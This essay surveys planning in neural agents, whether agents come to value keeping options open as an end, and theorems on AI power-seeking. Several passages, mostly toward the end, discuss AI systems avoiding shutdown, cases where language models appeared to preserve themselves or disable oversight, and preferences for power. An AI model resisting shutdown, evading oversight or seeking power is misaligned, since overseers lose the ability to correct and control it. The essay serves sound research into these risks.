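Leela's policy network learned from search, so it isn't a product of model-free training, but it shows how much a program can compute when it plays "without search". In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied what the network computes in one pass over a position. They selected 22,500 difficult puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker network didn't. Each puzzle had a best line of at least three moves, which began with Leela's first move, the opponent's reply and Leela's next move.

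Leela keeps a separate set of numbers for each square of the board. Jenner and colleagues replaced the numbers for one square with those from a slightly altered position, and measured how much less likely the network became to play the right first move. Replacing the numbers for the square where Leela's second move would land, in one of the middle layers, had an effect equivalent to cutting that probability from 50% to 13%. Excluding the square where the two positions differed and the one where the first move lands, the most influential of the other squares had less than a third of that effect, measured in log odds.

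The researchers also found a connection that carries information from the later move's square back to the first move's square. The network has about 1.5 million such connection strengths for each position. In more than 10% of the puzzles, setting this one to zero reduced the network's probability for the correct move by an amount comparable to a fall from 50% to 18%. A simple probe could predict Leela's move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy.

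Jenner and colleagues tested Leela on puzzles in which looking ahead is especially useful, and they don't suggest that it looks ahead in every position. The effects were stronger when the opponent's reply landed on the same square as Leela's first move, as it does when the opponent captures a sacrificed piece. Cruz's *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) found that the network can process information up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line of play, but that this varies greatly with the position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) found that the network doesn't always act on what it finds by looking ahead, because its learned priors sometimes override it.

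The gap between a program's strength with and without search therefore measures only what the *external* search adds. Some of the strength credited to stored knowledge comes from lookahead inside the network when it chooses an action.

### Reasoning in words

Language models can plan in a third way, by writing out their reasoning. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of one) at a time, with a limited amount of computation for each. That limits what it can work out if it has to answer immediately. Writing out its reasoning first lets it do more computation before answering and refer back to intermediate results, because each step becomes part of the input for the next.

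At the fork, a model could write that the sign will show the right door, so it will find the prize whichever door hides it, and that the hall is worth 1 and the corridor 0.6. It would be computing the expected maximum when needed, without a stored value for this hall. If the model read in its instructions that the sign was broken, the same reasoning would give the hall a value of 1/3.

*Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (2024) trains language models to plan in board games both internally and externally. In internal planning, the model develops the plan in its own text. In external planning, a separate search procedure uses the model to explore possible moves.

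Reinforcement learning can strengthen internal planning without adding a search program. DeepSeek-R1, a 2025 language model whose reasoning skills come mainly from reinforcement learning, sometimes stops partway through a solution, identifies a mistake and tries another approach. Bush and colleagues compare this with how their Sokoban agent abandons a blocked route.

More computation when choosing a move doesn't make up for poor knowledge of the game. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* calls OpenAI's o3, which won a 2025 chess exhibition on the website Kaggle, the best reasoning model at chess. But according to the paper, no language model was known to have reached competition level by reasoning in words as of April 2026. Ruoss and colleagues' transformer had reached grandmaster level two years earlier without writing out any reasoning. A chain of reasoning about chess is only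 useful if the language model keeps track of the pieces and judges the resulting positions well, just as MuZero's search is only useful with a good learned model and critic.

The written steps may also differ from the computation that produces the answer. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) lists this as an important uncertainty in interpreting language models' behavior. Researchers can test for it by altering a step and checking whether the answer changes to match, much as Bush and colleagues tested the Sokoban plans.

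### What model-free training leaves open

In discussing whether advanced AI would seek power, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that model-free training can produce agents that plan, while some other researchers expect it to produce agents that run only on competing habits. They point out that a description of model-free learning covers how the agent's policy changes over time but leaves open how the agent chooses an action in a given situation, which can involve planning inside the network. They expect very capable agents to plan because planning is a very flexible way to solve new problems.

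An agent that plans inside its network still depends on what that network has learned. Suppose a DRC agent has trained on many versions of the fork, has learned to plan for each sign, and can see the hall from where it stands. If the sign is scrambled in plain view, the agent could turn towards the corridor at once, with no change to its weights. If the sign is scrambled out of sight, the agent will keep planning as if it were reliable until it has seen the new sign in use. In either case, tabular Q-learning would have to correct its stored value for entering the hall. Both agents learned through model-free training, so we can't infer from the term "model-free" how an agent chooses its actions.

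## Can open options become an end in themselves for an agent that plans?

Planning agents can overrate open options for reasons such as noisy estimates, a poor model or an outdated critic. Overrating options as a means is different from valuing them as an end, but both can lead to the same behaviour. An agent that stays in a hall with three doors and opens none may have misjudged how useful the doors are, or it may value having the choice for its own sake.

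### The empty-door test

Economists have two accounts of what a menu is worth, and they disagree about items that nobody would ever choose. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, considers a person who picks a menu now and one item from it later. The person finds a menu at least as good as any smaller menu contained in it, and may like two menus combined better than either one alone. Under some further conditions, such a person behaves as if unsure what they will want later:

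```
value of a menu = Σ_s  max over items x in the menu of U(x, s)
```

Each s is one way things might turn out, and U(x, s) is how good item x would then be, weighted by the chance of s. In the hall, the three signs are the values of s. Door 1 or door 2 alone is worth 1/3, the two together are worth 2/3, and all three doors are worth 1. A fourth door that is always empty adds nothing, because it is not the best door under any sign.

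Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, rank menus by how much freedom they offer. They assume that all one-item menus offer equally little freedom, that two items offer more than one, and that adding the same new item to two menus doesn't change which offers more. For example, door 1 ties with door 3, so adding door 2 to each means doors 1 and 2 tie with doors 2 and 3. Door 2 ties with door 4, so adding door 3 to each means doors 2 and 3 tie with doors 3 and 4. Doors 1 and 2 therefore tie with doors 3 and 4. Pattanaik and Xu prove that these assumptions require ranking menus by their number of items, so an empty fourth door adds as much freedom as a useful one. They call this rule naive.

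To test this, an experimenter can offer the agent a fourth door that it knows is empty, in exchange for 0.05 of its reward. An agent that values doors only for what is behind them will refuse, but one that values having doors may accept. The most reward it will give up measures how much it values having one more door.

The agent must have enough experience to know that there is no reward behind the door and never will be. The experimenter also has to rule out noise, because the highest of four noisy estimates tends to exceed the highest of three. The agent should also keep learning while it gives up reward to keep the door open. If it stops doing so after a few visits, it had mistaken the open door for a means to more reward.

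### People pay to keep doors open

In *Keeping Doors Open*, Shin and Ariely (2004) ran a similar experiment on people. Players had 100 clicks in a computer game with three rooms. A click inside a room paid a few cents, and a click on another room's door moved the player there but paid nothing. In one version, a door shrank whenever the player clicked elsewhere, and vanished for good after 15 such clicks.

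The rooms all paid 3 cents a click on average, so the best plan was to pick one and stay. Players averaged 7.47 switches when the doors were permanent and 16.70 when they could vanish. Some of this switching may have been sensible, because the players had to learn what each room paid. But vanishing doors increased switching in a second experiment, even among players who knew in advance that the averages were equal. Players also made more visits in which they clicked once and went straight back, which used three clicks and taught them very little.

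In the last experiment, the rooms paid 2.5, 3 and 3.5 cents on average, and some players could bring back a vanished door for free. Those players still switched 10.38 times on average, compared with 6.06 for players with permanent doors. Shin and Ariely conclude that people dislike losing options more than they enjoy flexibility. Someone might therefore pay to keep an empty door open but refuse to buy a new one, so it makes sense to run the empty-door test for both choices.

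People do let doors go when some clearly pay more than others. In *When to Walk Away*, Ejova, Navarro and Perfors (2009) gave 32 people a version with nine doors. When all nine paid the same on average, players whose doors could vanish kept four to six of them open to the end. When the averages were 1, 3 or 5 points, they kept one to three open.

The habit may also suit other environments better than it suits this game. In *Foraging for Alternatives*, Neth, Engelmann and Mayrhofer (2014) told 63 students that the slot machines in one imaginary casino paid less the longer a player stayed, and that those in another paid more. The real payoffs followed neither pattern. The threat of losing a room increased switching most in the casino where payoffs supposedly fell, which is where a spare room would be most useful.

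Other experiments come closer to offering a choice with no practical value. Savage (2024), in *Replicating the "lure of choice" phenomenon*, describes work from 2003 in which people choosing between nightclubs or savings accounts tended to prefer an option that came with a further choice, even when the extra item was plainly worse. Freundt, Herz and Kopp (2026), in *Choosing (not) to choose*, removed almost all the practical benefit of choosing. They found two lotteries that a person liked equally, then asked how much the person would pay to choose between them instead of letting somebody else choose.

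Of 1,422 people, 53.8% would pay to choose, 19.1% were indifferent and 27.1% would pay to avoid choosing. The average payment was 5% of what the lotteries were worth. It fell by half when the alternative was a coin toss, so people were paying partly to stop another person from deciding for them. *A Cross-Country Study of Preferences for Choice Autonomy* (2025) found that such preferences were widespread in nine countries, though much stronger in some than in others.

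People can plan, so the ability to plan evidently doesn't prevent a creature from valuing choice beyond its usefulness. But people also have habits, and evolution may have made choosing pleasant in itself. In experiments, rats, pigeons and monkeys also prefer having a choice. We can't tell from these experiments whether anyone first valued options as a means and later came to value them as an end.

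### Why planning might prevent it

An agent that recomputes the hall's value at every decision stores no preference for the hall that could persist after the reasons for it are gone. If the agent searches exhaustively, all the way to the rewards, this is enough to prevent terminalization. Such an agent would give up no reward for the fourth door, because a door with nothing behind it never changes the maximum. But the calculation takes the model and the reward function as given, and practical planners also rely on a critic and a policy prior. Any of these four components could store an excessive preference for options, and search treats each of them differently.

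### In the critic

Suppose the agent is in the hall, the sign shows door 2, and the agent can wait as long as it likes before opening a door. Opening door 2 gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and the discount factor is 0.97. The critic values being in the hall at 1.5, which is 0.5 too high, perhaps because rooms with many doors were usually better than this one during training.

A search that looks h steps ahead counts this bonus only if it simulates waiting for all h steps. Discounting reduces the bonus to 0.97^h × 0.5, which is 0.43 at depth 5 and 0.11 at depth 50. At depth 5, the search values the whole plan of waiting at 0.97⁵ × 1.5, or 1.29. Opening the door is worth only 1, so the agent waits. On the next step it searches again and gets the same result, so it could wait indefinitely, with the predicted gain always five steps away.

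At a search depth of 14 or more, the estimated value of waiting is less than 1 and the agent opens the door. With MuZero's Atari discount factor of 0.997, the required depth is 135, which a search of 50 simulations can't reach. The result also depends on the agent being able to stay in the hall. If it had to leave on its next move, even a short search would reach the prize, and the critic's error would have no effect.

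Further training can correct the critic. Waiting brings no reward, so a one-step update moves the hall's estimate towards 0.97 times its current value. If each update moved it all the way, the estimate would fall from 1.5 to 1.14 after nine updates, and the agent, searching five steps ahead, would then open the door. With a realistic learning rate, this would take more updates.

Without discounting, this kind of update would never correct the error. The target for the hall would be the critic's own estimate of the hall, so the estimate would stay at 1.5. AlphaZero avoids this because it trains its critic on the results of finished games. No training method can correct the critic once training has stopped. An agent with a fixed critic and a shallow search could keep waiting in the hall for as long as it runs, much as if it valued the hall for its own sake.

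### In the policy prior

The agent's preference for open options could also be a habit. Suppose the critic is now accurate, but the prior assigns 90% probability to waiting and 10% to opening the right door, with the wrong doors left out. Opening the right door is worth 1, and waiting one step before opening it is worth 0.97.

Search will eventually override the prior, but it needs a large difference in value to do so quickly. Under Grill and colleagues' formula for the visit shares, 50 simulations raise the share for opening from 10% to only about 12%, and 800 raise it to about 21%, even if the search already knows both values exactly. If waiting halved the prize, 50 simulations would raise the share to about 71%.

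So search corrects habits that lose a lot of reward much faster than habits that lose a little, and keeping options open for one more step usually loses little. An agent that takes the most visited action would wait in the first two cases and then face the same decision again. By waiting repeatedly, it could lose the whole prize, even though each decision to wait seems to lose little.

Training gradually removes the habit because it trains the prior on the visit shares. A share of 12% becomes the new prior, the next search raises it a little further, and the cycle repeats.

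### In the model

A planner can also give up reward for the empty door because its model is wrong. Suppose the model predicts that the sign will point to the fourth door on one visit in ten. The agent then values the hall at 1 with that door and at 0.9 without it, so it will give up as much as 0.1 in reward to have the door. More search won't reduce this amount, because the search relies entirely on the model's predictions about the hall.

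This agent values the door as a means, like someone who buys insurance against something that can't happen. If it keeps visiting the hall and the sign never points to the fourth door, its model should improve and it should stop giving up reward to keep that door open. The agent would fail the empty-door test at first only because it didn't yet know the door was empty.

Evidence may not help if the model can't represent the difference. Suppose half the four-door halls in the agent's experience had a prize of 1.4 behind the fourth door, and the other half had an empty fourth door and were worth 1. A model that sorts halls only by their number of doors will value them all at 1.2. The agent will give up as much as 0.2 in reward for a fourth door, even if that door is marked "empty". More visits to empty doors will lower the average, but the agent still won't distinguish the two kinds of hall.

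Aronowitz's point about which outcomes an agent distinguishes applies here. An agent that describes every situation by how many options it has left will keep comparing situations by that number, whatever its reward function contains.

### In the reward function

Now suppose the reward function itself gives the agent 0.05 for every step it spends in the hall with all the doors unopened. Waiting one step and then opening the right door is worth 0.05 + 0.97, or 1.02, which is more than opening it at once. The same comparison applies on every later step, so the agent never opens a door. Waiting forever is worth 0.05/0.03, or 1.67.

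Any bonus above 0.03 per step has this effect, because the agent loses 0.03 by delaying the prize for one step. With a discount factor of 0.997, a bonus above 0.003 is enough. A smaller bonus can trap an agent that discounts the future less.

Deeper search weakened the critic's bonus, but it doesn't weaken this one, because the agent collects it at every step and not just at the leaf. Deeper search also lets the agent find the hall from further away and plan a route there. Training doesn't weaken the bonus either, because the critic learns that the hall is worth 1.67, which is correct under this reward function. Here the agent values open options as an end, and planning makes it better at getting them.

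The bonuses in Lo and colleagues' subgoal method avoid this problem because later losses offset them. An agent that gained Φ by entering the hall would lose a little with every step it stayed there, since γΦ − Φ is negative when Φ is positive.

If an agent did give up reward to keep the empty door open, an experimenter could look for the cause by changing one part of the agent at a time. The table shows how each change should affect the amount of reward the agent gives up.

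| Where the liking is stored | Search deeper | Continue training | Plan with the real environment instead of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic | shrinks | shrinks | no direct change |
| Policy prior | shrinks | shrinks, slowly if the habit is cheap | no direct change |
| Model | no change | shrinks if the model can tell the doors apart | disappears |
| Reward function | stays or grows | stays | stays |

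### How a learned reward can turn means into ends

A designer could add a bonus for open options to the reward function to speed up learning. Marklund and colleagues show how such a bonus can also end up there unintentionally when the reward function is learned from people's choices.

In their three-state example, the agent should keep cycling through the states but stays in the unpleasant instrumental one. Suppose it leaves the common state on one step in a hundred, and the terminal state gives a reward of 100. Cycling then gives an average reward of about 0.97 per step, while staying in the instrumental state gives −1.

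Marklund and colleagues say that a learned reward r̂ *conflates* reward and value if it is a mixture of the two, apart from a change of scale:

```
c · r̂ + k = (1 − β) · r + β · V*       with c > 0 and 0 < β ≤ 1
```

Here r is the true reward, and V* is how much more reward an agent that acts as well as possible can expect from a state than its long-run average would bring. c and k only stretch and shift the scale, which doesn't affect the best policy, and β is the degree of conflation. The table gives the figures for this example, with V* measured from the common state.

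| State | True reward | V* | Learned reward with β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Instrumental | −1 | 97.1 | 3.9 |
| Terminal | 100 | 99.0 | 99.95 |

The instrumental state has nearly the same value as the terminal state because it is one step away. With 5% of that value mixed in, staying in the instrumental state earns 3.9 per step under the learned reward, while cycling earns about 1.0. An agent that optimizes the learned reward will therefore stay. In this example, any β above about 0.02 is enough to make it stay.

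The general theorem shows that however small the conflation β is, the best policy under the learned reward is the worst under the true reward if the terminal reward is large enough and the common state is hard enough to leave. For a β of 0.01, the proof shows that a terminal reward above 90,000 and a chance of leaving below one in 300 are enough.

A value of 97.1 for the instrumental state would be correct in a critic. Search adds a critic's estimate once, at the leaf, as a forecast of future rewards. If the same number is in the reward function, the agent collects it on every step it spends in that state, whether or not the later rewards arrive. The theorem is therefore about learned rewards and gives no reason to think an agent with an accurate critic will treat means as ends.

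The mixing can arise in a common method of reward learning, in which a person compares two short clips of behaviour and the program looks for rewards that would explain the choice. Suppose each clip shows a single move from the same starting state s₀:

```
the person judges a clip by:    r(s₀) + V*(next state)
the program assumes:            r̂(s₀) + r̂(next state)
```

Both clips start in the same state, so it cancels out. The person's choices then depend only on the difference in V* between the two next states, and the program fits them by giving r̂ the same differences. Marklund and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and enough comparisons to link all the states, r̂ equals V* plus a constant, which is complete conflation (β = 1). In the example above, any terminal reward greater than about 1.01 would then lead to the worst policy. Longer clips include more of the real rewards,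 so r̂ becomes a mixture of reward and value.

At the fork, someone who knew about the sign would prefer a clip of the agent entering the hall to a clip of it entering the corridor. The program would then assign reward to being in the hall. If the agent could wait there, it would have a reason never to open a door. The same could happen if another AI system compared the clips, provided that it also judged each one by the reward expected to follow.

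A 2018 Atari experiment by Ibarz and colleagues seems to show this happening. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent must use a ladder to reach a key, and collecting the key leads to the end of the level, after which the agent can earn nothing more. The learned reward function rewarded the agent for reaching the top of the ladder, and the trained agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely.

Marklund and colleagues also apply the idea to shutdown. If a person wants an AI system to shut down, each step towards shutdown is valuable as a means, and a learned reward function may reward those steps. The system would have to stay on to keep collecting that reward. This example is hypothetical, and they caution that real learned rewards are unlikely to fit their definition exactly. They expect trouble where the most rewarding states are hard to revisit and the agent can stay in a state with high value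 but little reward. A state with many open options often has high value but little reward, because its value lies in what the agent could do next.

Conflation can be avoided. Marklund and colleagues cite work by Knox and colleagues in which people judge how good an action is compared with the best one available. If a program learned these judgements exactly, using them as rewards would leave the best policy unchanged. In the hall, opening the right door would score 0 and waiting would score −0.03, so the agent would gain nothing by waiting. But when the program only approximated the judgements, agents trained on the approximations did poorly in several test environments.

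### Does a planner pursue reward or its own estimates?

AI safety researchers disagree about what goal an agent like AlphaZero pursues. Some argue that trained agents don't generally aim at reward. In their view, reward strengthens whatever computation came before it, so the trained agent may have goals unrelated to reward. For example, an agent that earned reward by collecting keys might end up pursuing keys even when they bring no reward. These researchers can still make an exception for an agent that predicts rewards and chooses the plan with the highest total.

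Others reply that the exception covers fewer agents than it seems to, because most planners score the futures they imagine with a learned value function, or critic, rather than by looking up the reward. Except near the end of a game, AlphaZero's search compares the critic's estimates, so it optimizes for the critic's score. Supporters of this view expect the same of much more capable systems. It is hard to see how a programmer could write a reward function that scores a half-formed idea for a new kind of microscope, but a learned value function could score it.

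Training moves the critic towards the true reward, but whether the difference eventually disappears depends on the algorithm and the environment. An agent in a changing world can't try every action, and some actions can't be undone, so parts of its value function may never be corrected.

Part of this disagreement is about timescale. A search that looks h steps ahead gives each plan this score:

```
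score = r₁ + γ r₂ + … + γ^(h−1) r_h + γ^h v(leaf)
```

The r terms are predicted rewards and v is the critic's estimate. In the opening of a chess game every r is 0, so the search compares plans only by v. In the last few moves, it can use real results. Over training, the rewards determine what v becomes. If an experimenter froze the critic and then reversed the reward for winning, the agent would at first keep playing to win from any position where the search couldn't reach the end of the game. If the critic could learn, the agent would in time start playing to lose.

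In the hall, an agent whose critic overrates open doors pursues them in the first sense, because they determine its current actions. It doesn't pursue them in the second sense if further experience would correct the critic. The error therefore counts as terminalization only if the agent has stopped learning or avoids that experience.

Another argument is that agents with limited computing power can't keep means and ends apart, because they can't derive every action from their final goals and so adopt intermediate goals that they pursue directly. Similarly, a company hires staff who then influence its goals. Critics point out that people often do a job for years without coming to love it. They add that an agent should still drop a goal it holds as a means once it stops believing that the goal helps.

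Both views could be right about an agent that plans at two levels. Suppose an upper planner gives a lower one the goal of reaching the hall and keeping all the doors available. That goal works as a reward function for the lower planner, so keeping options open is an end for it. For the agent as a whole, it is still a means, as long as the upper planner withdraws the goal once the sign is in view and the lower planner then stops pursuing it.

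## Does an agent that works out the worth of options each time seek less power?

An agent that works out the value of its options each time does not necessarily seek less power. It will drop options when they stop being useful, but it will collect them whenever they help. Similarly, a company that wants cash only for what it can buy may still want a lot of it.

### Power as an average over goals

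Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define the power of a state by averaging its optimal value over many possible reward functions R:

```
power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ · E_R [ V*_R(s) − R(s) ]
```

Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for already being in the state, which the agent can't influence. The factor in front converts the total reward into a reward per step, which keeps power bounded as γ approaches 1.

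Suppose each state's reward is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A state that the agent can never leave then has a power of 1/2. If the agent can choose between two states to stay in, its power is 2/3, and with three it is 3/4. The same averages made the random chess program favour positions with more moves, although the random numbers in that case were one program's evaluations and here they are the goals of many possible agents.

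The formula also resembles option value, but the agent already knows its reward function and isn't waiting to learn anything. Only the observer is unsure what that function is. An agent whose favourite state is behind door 3 will enter the hall to reach it, and the other two doors make no difference to its choice. Agents can therefore tend to move towards states with more options even if none of them values having options.

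### Counting goals at the fork

Suppose the agent at the fork knows what is behind every door, so it doesn't need the sign. The corridor and the three doors hold rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 3 in some order, and all four take equally long to reach. There are 24 arrangements, six for each row of the table.

| Reward in the corridor | Best door | Average door | Choice if the agent will take the best door | Choice if it will pick doors at random |
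|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | corridor | corridor |
| 2 | 3 | 1.33 | hall | corridor |
| 1 | 3 | 1.67 | hall | hall |
| 0 | 3 | 2 | hall | hall |

An agent that will take the best door enters the hall in 18 of the 24 arrangements. An agent that will pick a door at random, and values the hall accordingly, enters it in 12, or half, so it has no overall tendency towards the hall.

Turner and colleagues prove a general result about optimal agents choosing between two actions. It has two main conditions:

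- The larger set of possible futures must contain a copy of the smaller one, after swapping some pairs of states. At the fork, we can swap the corridor with door 1.
- The agent must be able to reach the states in either set only by taking the corresponding action now. It can't try the corridor first and then go to the hall.

Then, for any reward function and discount factor, at least as many rearrangements of the rewards favour the action with more futures as favour the other action. "Most" can therefore mean only half, although the tendency is strict if the larger set of futures includes an extra one that could be uniquely best. The proof assumes finitely many states, all fully visible to the agent.

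However, more power isn't always worth a detour. In one of Turner and colleagues' examples, one junction leads to three end states and another leads to two of the same three. With random rewards, the first junction has more power (3/4 against 2/3), but going there is optimal for only a third of reward functions, because the agent needs it only when the third end state is the best.

### Better planners can use more options

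The power-seeking result applies to optimal behaviour, whether the agent stores its values or recomputes them each time. Q-learning with a fully accurate table makes the same choices as an exhaustive search, so recomputing the values doesn't weaken the tendency to seek power. An agent that learns the values of its current policy may show this tendency only as the policy improves.

Turner and colleagues also define power for limited agents, by replacing the optimal policy with the best one the agent knows. Their example has five end states, but reaching two of them requires finding a single correct action among an astronomical number. With random rewards as before, an agent that acts at random has a power of 1/2 at the start. One that can plan a route to the three easy end states has 3/4, and one that can reach all five has 5/6. The limited planner should prefer the branch with two easy end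 states, while the perfect planner should prefer the branch with one easy and two hard ones. Better search can therefore lead an agent to seek options that it previously couldn't use.

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, show that an agent can tend to seek power without being optimal, as long as it is *retargetable*, meaning that changing its goal can move it from one set of outcomes to another. In six of the arrangements counted above, the planner goes to the corridor. Swapping the corridor's reward with that of any of the three doors sends it to the hall instead, which gives 18 different arrangements. In general, if every goal that favours the smaller set of outcomes has n such rearrangements, and all these rearrangements are different, at least n times as many goals favour the larger set.

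Weak learners may not be retargetable. DQN, a program that trains a neural network with Q-learning, doesn't learn to leave the first room of *Montezuma's Revenge*, whatever values the designer gives the game's items. A program that explores better can fetch a sword from another room when the sword is worth more than the key in the first room. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more capable algorithms will generally be more retargetable, because people want to use them for many tasks.

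Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, assume that an agent learns a random one of the many reward functions that would make its behaviour in training optimal. The agent then meets a new situation in which it can shut down or carry on, and from which it can't return to any state it saw in training.

Swapping rewards among the new states doesn't affect how well a goal fits the training data. So if a goal favours shutdown, we can swap the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state that the agent can keep revisiting, and the new goal will favour avoiding shutdown. With n suitable states, at least n/(n + 1) of the goals that favour one choice over the other favour avoiding shutdown, so with nine states the share is at least 90%.

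A state is suitable if the agent's discounted visits to it add up to more than one, because the agent collects the reward for shutdown only once. With a discount factor of 0.97, this includes any state that the agent can reach within about 115 steps and then stay in. A MuZero search of 50 simulations couldn't look that far ahead, so a real planner might not respond to all the states that the theorem covers.

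### Do random goals tell us about trained agents?

Counting possible goals doesn't show how likely training is to produce each one. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, imagines an agent that assigns a value of 3 to shutdown and at most 2 to anything else. Many rearrangements of those values would make it avoid shutdown, but the agent acts on the values it has. To predict that similar agents will avoid shutdown, we would need a reason to think training could easily have given them the rearranged values.

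Turner and colleagues accept part of this. They point out that designers try to specify good reward functions, so the possible rearrangements aren't all equally likely. Krakovna and Kramar get closer to real training by excluding goals that don't fit the training data. But they still draw at random from the remaining goals, and they assume a complete break between familiar and new states. A network that applies what it learned about shutdown to new situations wouldn't satisfy those assumptions.

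Thorstad also shows that the count depends on how we divide up the world. Suppose we replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can move between but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. Designers could then contain an agent by giving it enough harmless states to move between. If we reply that a sensible agent would treat all those states as much the same, we can no longer assume that every state gets its own independent reward.

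One possible repair is to count the features the agent cares about. In part of their analysis of *Montezuma's Revenge*, Turner and Tadepalli attach rewards to four kinds of item instead of to every possible screen. Extra copies of a Dreamland state with the same features would then add nothing. But the tendency would depend on which features a trained agent values, and we would have to study the agent to find out.

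### How much power would an agent want?

Even an agent that finds power useful may not use every means to get it. Thorstad gives the example of money, which helps with many goals, yet most people don't rob banks to get it because they also care about others and the law. A planner can make the same trade-off if its reward function penalizes the harm it would do. The theorems concern which action is best under a given reward function, so they don't show that the reward function will leave out such harms.

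In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin questions whether existing accounts of what it means to promote a goal support the dangerous conclusion. As Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung summarise the argument, seizing extreme amounts of power doesn't generally serve a goal better than seeking moderate amounts. They reply that this depends on the goal. "Have fun tonight" gives an agent little use for vast resources, but "maximize pleasure" has no limit in space or time. They also expect that a sufficiently superior agent would have to give up little to gain power.

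In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow considers rational agents with randomly chosen desires and finds that they would be biased towards leaving less to chance and preserving their desires. According to Thorstad, Gallow also finds a tendency to keep options open, but argues that disempowering people might close off options, for example by leaving fewer agents to interact with. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung object that Gallow mostly analyses single decisions, whereas they expect the dangerous cases to involve sequences of decisions.

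*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) analyses sequences directly and partly defends the claim that power is useful for most goals. But Tarsney also proves that we often can't rank an agent's choices by power unless we know something about its goals, because one choice might be better for some goals and another for others. The prediction that agents will seek power is more reliable when an agent has a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power, because being able to bring about any outcome is at least as useful as any narrower set of choices, whatever the agent wants.

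### Two ways to gather too many options

Two agents, a planner and a hoarder, face the 24 arrangements. The planner enters the hall only when the best reward is there. The hoarder always enters it, because it values having three doors.

The hoarder is easier to predict than the planner if we don't know the rewards. If we guess "hall" every time, we will be right about the hoarder in all 24 cases and about the planner in 18. If we know the rewards, we can predict both perfectly. To predict a real planner, we also need to know what its model and critic have learned.

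The planner should be easier to redirect than the hoarder. If the designer raises the corridor's reward to 4, the planner will go there at its next decision, provided the change also reaches any stored values it uses. The hoarder will still enter the hall unless the new reward outweighs the value it places on doors. At the extreme, the hoarder resembles what Turner and Tadepalli call a stubborn decision rule, which makes the same choice whatever goal it receives.

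But a planner may seek just as many options after we change its goal, because many of the new goals we might choose would also benefit from them. A planner that foresees the change might also try to prevent it. The bias towards preserving desires that Gallow describes suggests that it would, but *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* disputes that rational agents tend to preserve their goals. It argues that an agent that has abandoned a goal can no longer fail at it, so abandoning it need not be irrational.

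The hoarder is also easier to notice, because it may fail the empty-door test. A planner that passes could still gather a lot of power when power is useful. To detect this, testers would have to offer it options that help with its goal and see how far it goes to get them. If the goal is open-ended, extra resources might keep helping indefinitely, so the planner could behave like the hoarder for a very long time.

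These comparisons follow from the definitions in small problems where we can see the reward function. They are conjecture for trained systems, because one network might combine planning with a stored value for having options. Turner and colleagues also only conjecture that optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at others' expense. Removing planning would not necessarily prevent power-seeking. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that an agent run by habits could seek power too, if training had strengthened the habits that served its goals.

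### What language models prefer

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether language models value some situations as means to others. They asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes, and fitted a number to each outcome for how strongly the model preferred it. For this test they wrote 20 two-step processes, each with two starting states and two end states. One starting state might lead to the good end state 70% of the time, and the other 20%.

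If the good ending is worth 1 and the bad one 0, the starting states should be worth 0.7 and 0.2. Mazeika and colleagues looked for the end-state rewards that best explained each model's preferences over all four states. The fit improved substantially as models became more capable. The fit stayed poor when the researchers substituted unrealistic probabilities, so adjustable rewards alone don't explain the result.

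The test can't show whether a model worked out the 0.7 or had stored it. A model might have learned from its training text that people like the first situation. The standard prompt told models to answer with only "A" or "B", so any calculation had to happen inside the network and left no written reasoning to examine.

Mazeika and colleagues also rated outcomes by how much power they would give an AI. Models' preferences had a moderate positive correlation with non-coercive power, and this correlation didn't change with capability. More capable models had stronger preferences against coercive power, with some exceptions. They were also more averse to futures in which their own preferences had reversed. Mazeika and colleagues caution that this aversion doesn't show that current models actively resist such changes. A correlation with power also can't show whether a model values power as a means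 or as an end.

A model's behavior could be more informative than its stated preferences. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung cite several experiments from 2024 in which language models appeared to act to preserve themselves or disable oversight. They think the most straightforward interpretation is that the models were pursuing instrumental goals, though this depends partly on how far the models' written reasoning can be trusted. *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals* (Fourie, 2025) describes the empirical evidence on such goals as limited.

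A model that writes "I must stay on to finish the task" gives the reason a planner would have, but it might be repeating a familiar story about machines. An experimenter could test this by telling it that another system will finish the task equally well. If the model resists shutdown only to finish the task, and it treats that claim as true, it should stop resisting.
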